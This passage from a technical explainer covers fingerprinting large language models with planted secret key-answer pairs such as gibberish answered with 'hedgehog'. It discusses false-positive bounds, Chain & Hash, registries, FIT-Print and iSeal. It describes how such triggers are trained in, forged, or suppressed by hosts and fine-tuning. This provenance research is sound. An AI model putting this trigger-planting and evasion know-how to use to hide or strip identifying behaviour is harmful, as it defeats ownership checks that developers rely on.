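The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from measurements on four models before fingerprinting. The average probability of the assigned answers ranged from about 1 in 80 million to about 1 in 2,000, so rounding up to 1 in 1,000 is cautious for those models. But even when the average is low, the assigned answer to a single key may be a natural reply. A publisher can check for this by trying every key on a range of unrelated models before release.

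The threshold should also depend on how many suspects the publisher tests. Screening 100,000 unrelated models with the two-match rule would produce four or five false alarms. With a four-match rule, the expected number is about 0.00002.

### When every key has the same answer

The matches may not be independent. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* uses "hedgehog" as the answer to all ten keys, so anything that makes a model answer one piece of gibberish with that word may also make it answer the others that way. In the extreme case, where the ten keys always succeed or fail together, the chance of ten false matches would be the same as the chance of one, which is one in 1,000, however many keys the publisher tried.

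An unrelated model is unlikely to respond this way by accident, but it could easily do so if another company had followed the same published recipe and kept the same answer. In the LLaMA2 13B model that Xu and colleagues trained further on Dolly, 35.7% of imitation keys produced "hedgehog". If another company's model matched the publisher's keys at that rate, independently for each key, it would have a 92% chance of matching at least two out of ten and about an even chance of matching at least four, so both companies could sincerely claim the same model.

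The simplest remedy is for each publisher to choose its own answer, preferably a different one for each key. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) uses such one-to-one pairs. A model that tends to give one particular answer would then match only the key with that answer.

A publisher who has already released a model with a shared answer could mix the real keys with decoys, made by the same procedure but never used in training. Suppose a tester tries 10 real keys and 990 decoys, and exactly four prompts produce the answer, all of them real keys. If the suspect had never been trained on the real keys, the chance that all four would fall among them is

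$$\binom{10}{4} \Big/ \binom{1000}{4} \approx 5 \times 10^{-9}.$$

This calculation doesn't need independent matches, because it relies only on the random choice of which strings became keys. It is also useful when the trigger is loose. All the real keys worked in the LLaMA2 13B model above. There were probably eight, judging by the scores. If so, the chance of all eight succeeding at the decoys' rate of 35.7% is about 0.0003. That is fairly good evidence that the model learned those particular keys, but much weaker evidence than if the calculation had used a match rate of one in 1,000.

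### Answers drawn at random

Perinucleus sampling, which picks a sensible but uncommon answer, has a false-positive bound that doesn't depend on measuring other models. The publisher draws each answer at random from $k$ candidate tokens. A model that knows nothing about the draw can't match it more than $1/k$ of the time on average, even if it always gives one of the candidates. For $M$ keys and a rule that requires at least $m$ matches, Nasery and colleagues use a standard inequality for sums of independent events to show that

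$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right),$$

provided that $m$ is larger than $M/k$. With $k = 3$, as in their experiments, this gives:

| Keys tested | Matches required | Bound on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 40 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 60 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,024 | 410 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Forty matches out of 100 prove almost nothing under this bound, because a model that always chose one of the three candidates would get about 33 right by luck. The same 40% is good evidence with 1,024 keys, because the share matched by luck is likely to be closer to a third.

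The bound is very loose for ordinary models. Nasery and colleagues tested 1,024 pairs on publicly available models without the fingerprint, and most gave the planted answer a probability well below 0.1 on most keys. Replacing the rate of 1/3 with 0.1 lowers the bound for 40 matches out of 100 to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Nasery and colleagues also compared six fingerprinted models with 14 unrelated ones and found that ten keys were enough to separate the two groups fairly well.

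Unlike an empirical rate, the bound covers close relatives of the publisher's model, including the original from before fingerprinting. All three candidates are plausible answers for the original, but its answer can't depend on which one the publisher drew.

### Chain & Hash

This arithmetic holds only if the publisher chose the pairs without looking at the suspect model's answers. A dishonest claimant could ask somebody else's model odd questions, write down the replies, and present the pairs as a fingerprint in which every key matches.

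Chain & Hash, by Russinovich and colleagues, is meant to prevent this by taking the choice of answers away from the claimant. It uses a cryptographic hash function, SHA-256, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen number. The publisher assigns the answers as follows:

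1. Write a set $Q$ of questions, usually ten.
2. Take a list $R$ of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
3. For each question $q_i$, join the question, the whole set and the whole list into one text, and compute its hash.
4. Use the last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, to pick the reply.

In symbols, the position of the reply in the list is

$$j_i = \text{SHA-256}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256,$$

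where $\|$ means joining texts end to end. The questions form a chain because every hash includes all of them. Changing one word in one question reassigns all ten answers, so a claimant can't adjust the pairs one at a time until they fit a particular model.

The hash also makes it unlikely that an unrelated model will match because of a shared habit, such as beginning every reply with "Sure". Any given question had only a 1 in 256 chance of being assigned that answer, so such a model has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of matching at least two out of ten.

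#### How hard is it to forge a chain?

Russinovich and colleagues describe forgery without fine-tuning as computationally infeasible. They calculate that the chance of guessing all $k$ assigned replies is at most $(1/256)^k$, which for ten questions is less than one in $10^{24}$. But their rule requires only two matches out of ten, which is much easier to achieve.

A claimant could forge a match with a stranger's model by picking ten questions that it already answers with replies from the list, then reordering the list until enough of the assigned answers match. Each reordering changes every hash and so assigns new answers, without further queries to the model. It has a chance of about 1 in 1,500 of giving at least two matches, so a computer would find a suitable order almost immediately. Requiring four matches would raise the average to about 21 million attempts, which is still practical.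 Requiring all ten would make forgery infeasible, but ordinary fine-tuning could then easily make a genuine claim fail.

The hash is therefore much more convincing if the claimant deposited the questions and the list of replies before the suspect model existed. Publishing a hash of the file that contains them would be enough. This reveals nothing useful about the questions, and the claimant can later produce the file and show that its hash matches the published one. Using a standard list of replies in a fixed order would also give the claimant one less thing to vary.

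#### Who was first?

Even a correctly constructed chain doesn't show when it was made. Someone who downloads an open model can write new questions, compute the correct answers and train the model to give them. The resulting fingerprint would be cryptographically valid, even though that person had no part in making the original model.

Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by testing the earliest public version. Suppose a publisher releases model $M$. Company A fine-tunes it into $M_0$ and adds its own fingerprint, and company B fine-tunes $M_0$ into $M_1$. Both the publisher and company A can show a match on $M_1$, but their results on the earlier models differ:

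| Model | Publisher's fingerprint | Company A's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | present | absent |
| $M_0$ | present | present |
| $M_1$ | present | present |

Company A's model contains the publisher's fingerprint, but the publisher's model does not contain company A's, so company A's model descends from the publisher's. Both claims about $M_1$ are true, since it descends from both models.

The rule works less well for a model that leaks before its release, as Miqu did. The earliest public copy could then already contain the leaker's fingerprint. The true developer would need other dated evidence, such as a deposited copy of the weights.

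### Three kinds of false claim

Xu and colleagues consider a hypothetical dispute in which one publisher releases a fingerprinted model and, a few months later, another publisher releases an unrelated model with its own fingerprint. They ask whether the first publisher could falsely claim the second model.

With the full-parameter variant, the main danger is that someone falsely claims to own a model by using a generic key, which many models would answer the same way. Xu and colleagues admit that such a claim is hard to rebut and propose that an independent organisation should require unique keys. Testing the key on other models would also expose the false claim, because the claimant would appear to own those models too.

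With the F-Adapter variant, where the tester attaches a private adapter to the suspect's embedding table, they consider three cases.

In Case I, the claimant applies the existing adapter to the newcomer's embeddings. This failed in the GPT-J test described earlier.

In Case II, the claimant keeps the old key but trains a new adapter on the newcomer's model until the planted answer appears. Nobody else has seen the adapter, so nobody can tell when the claimant made it. Training the adapter also changes the embedding table, which could expose the claimant, but the claimant can explain the difference by saying that the newcomer took the fingerprinted model and trained it further.

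Case III applies when the newcomer's model is derived from some base model. The claimant plants a fingerprint in that base model and then claims every model descended from it. This claim can be plausible because a model can carry several publishers' fingerprints, as LLaMA2 7B did in the three-stage experiment. A second fingerprint therefore does not prove that the first is false.

#### The registry

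For Cases II and III, Xu and colleagues rely on a trusted third party. Each publisher would deposit its key and adapter with the third party when it releases a model, and users would disregard claims from anyone who hadn't. A claimant would have to use the deposited adapter. An adapter trained later on someone else's model would almost certainly have different weights, so the third party would reject it.

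This argument is sound as long as the real developer registers promptly. Otherwise, a dishonest rival could download the model, train an adapter on it and register first. A user who trusted only registered publishers would then believe the rival. The registry would also have to compare the deposit date with the model's release date.

The registry would be a security risk, since anyone who obtained an adapter from it could start searching for the keys. Xu and colleagues suggest publishing part of the adapter and keeping only a small remainder secret, but they don't test this. They concede that setting up a fair third party is often harder than the verification, and they list verification without a third party as future work.

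#### Which variant is more exposed?

The F-Adapter is harder for users to discover by accident but easier for a publisher to abuse:

| | Full-parameter | F-Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester runs | the suspect model | the suspect's embedding table with the claimant's adapter and layers |
| What a claimant could make afterwards | keys and answers chosen to fit the suspect | a new adapter that produces the planted answer |
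| What would expose the fraud | trying the keys on unrelated models, dated keys | a dated copy of the adapter |

In a full-parameter test, the claimant supplies only text. If a stranger hosts the suspect model, the claimant cannot plant anything in it, and dated keys remove most of the doubt about a match. In an F-Adapter test, the claimant supplies nearly all of the model that gives the answer. Dated keys are not enough here, because someone could train an adapter today for a key deposited years ago.

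### Registering something that fits everyone

An early registration date doesn't help if the fingerprint is too general. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study this kind of false claim, mainly for intrinsic fingerprints of image classifiers. The methods they attack compare how two models respond to a set of test images. A dishonest developer can choose images so easy that any competent classifier gives nearly the same confident output, and register them early. Other people's later models will then look like copies.

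They made images easier by adjusting the pixels slightly to increase the source model's confidence. With a comparison method called ModelDiff, this reduced the average distance between independent models and the source from 0.131 to 0.093 on a dataset of dog photographs. Genuine copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent models now appeared closer to the source than the copies did. Another method, Zest, did somewhat better. Its distance for independent models fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the 0.095 for genuine copies.

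To address this, Shao and colleagues require the outputs to encode a specific signature. In most of their experiments, the signature is a small picture of a file and a pen, stored as 256 black or white squares. The developer adjusts the test images until measurements of the source model's outputs reproduce the picture. The verifier then takes the same measurements from a suspect model and counts the squares that don't match the picture.

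If every square were a coin toss, a suspect would get about half of them wrong. For $n$ squares and a maximum error rate $\tau$, the chance of passing by luck is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{\lfloor \tau n \rfloor} \binom{n}{d} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}.$$

Shao and colleagues wanted the chance of a false match to be at most one in a billion, which for 256 squares allows an error rate of up to 31.6%, or 80 wrong squares. All 48 copied or modified models passed, with error rates of at most 22.7%, and none of the 144 comparisons with independent models produced a match.

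The formula applies to random images, but a cheat would optimise them. When the researchers tried to build a signature that also appeared in independent models, the error rates stayed above the threshold, but they have no formal proof that a better attempt would fail. Their method also depends on a trusted registry with timestamps, which does not yet exist, though they suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could run one.

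Planted answers avoid part of this problem because they have a specific target. Answering gibberish with "hedgehog" is as arbitrary as a picture of a pen. But a claimant could still register easy questions with obvious answers, or reorder a Chain & Hash list until it assigned "Sure" to questions that most models answer that way. A registry should test each deposited fingerprint on several unrelated models and reject it if any of them match.

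### Identifying a particular copy

A publisher who gives the weights to several companies may want to know which one leaked a copy. Nasery and colleagues assign each of $M$ fingerprints to a random share $p$ of the copies. When a suspect model answers a key correctly, every copy with that fingerprint gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source.

With 2,048 fingerprints and $p = 0.243$, the true source would score about 498 points if every fingerprint worked, and any other copy would score about 121. Because of this gap, the source can still be identified if some fingerprints disappear. In simulations with 2,048 copies, the method nearly always identified a culprit even when three companies had pooled their copies, as long as there were more than 2,048 fingerprints. The method is guaranteed only to find at least one member of the group, so it does not clear the others.

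Testing can reveal keys, so Nasery and colleagues advise treating each key as public after one use. A publisher with ten keys might therefore be able to prove its case only once.

### When the answer doesn't appear

A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the company running a model can hide the fingerprint unintentionally. Most services add a system prompt, which can change how the model replies to a key. Russinovich and colleagues planted the 2024 fingerprint in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its strength, the probability the model assigns to the planted answer.

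The fingerprint was strong without a system prompt and with "You are a helpful AI assistant." Adding that the assistant always answers courteously reduced the strength to below 0.04. With the other system prompts, such as an instruction to answer like a pirate, it fell below 0.0001. At a strength of 0.04, a service that samples its answers would produce "hedgehog" at most once in 25 attempts on average, and a service that always chooses the most likely token would almost certainly never produce it.

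Chain & Hash failed in the same way as the 2024 method when its training examples had no varied system prompts, and it failed in every model under the pirate instruction. Adding many different system prompts to the training examples kept its strength above 99% for random keys under all seven test prompts, and raised its average strength for natural questions to 82.8%.

Nasery and colleagues found a similar improvement for Perinucleus fingerprints:

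| Pairs planted | Varied prompts in training? | Detected without an added prompt | Detected with an added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | no | 99.2% | 55.1% |
| 1,024 | yes | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| 4,096 | no | 99.3% | 54.2% |
| 4,096 | yes | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The training behind this improvement may also make the model worse at following instructions, since it teaches the model to ignore them whenever a key appears. Russinovich and colleagues tested the public Perinucleus code with an option that trains on the chat format. Detection under unusual system prompts rose from below 10% to about 90%, but the model no longer followed system prompts reliably in ordinary conversations. A publisher should check for this problem before releasing a model.

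#### A host who is trying to hide

A host who fully controls a model's outputs can defeat any black-box test, but some methods try to make this harder. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues consider a host who may alter replies and may also share any keys learned in court with others, who then train their models to stop giving the set answers to those keys.

Their scheme assigns much of the work to a registration authority and a judge. The authority generates a random secret of 32 hexadecimal digits, one of about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities. It uses this secret to build a small encoder, a fixed network that turns ordinary text into what looks like gibberish. It also chooses the texts to encode, which were mostly news items in the experiments. The publisher then trains its model to recover each original text from the encoded version.

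To test a suspect model, the judge encodes one of the chosen texts, enters the result and measures how closely the reply resembles the original text. The reply doesn't have to match exactly, and the planted output also includes an error-correcting code, whose redundant symbols let the judge repair limited damage. The judge uses a different text for each dispute.

Since the authority picks both the secret and the texts, the publisher can't choose them to fit a particular suspect. Changing the texts also makes a disclosed key less useful to someone trying to remove the fingerprint. If a planted fingerprint uses ten separate pairs, or one shared answer, training against the pairs disclosed in court may remove the rest. In this scheme the model has learned a general way of decoding, and training it to forget one example left the others working.

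Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 12 models under more than ten kinds of attack, some of which reduced the 2024 fingerprint's success rate to zero. Encoders built from wrong secrets never triggered a match, even when the secret was nearly right. Fingerprinting lowered the average SuperGLUE score slightly for LLaMA2 13B, from 60% to 59%, but substantially for Mistral 7B, from 64% to 55%.

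The scheme also needs even more trust than the 2024 registry. The authority and the judge have to keep the encoder and the unused texts secret, and the publisher has to accept their verdict. The security proof assumes that the encoder is linear and that an opponent has seen only a limited number of examples. The error-correcting code can correct only a limited number of changes, so a host who changes enough of a reply can still prevent a match.
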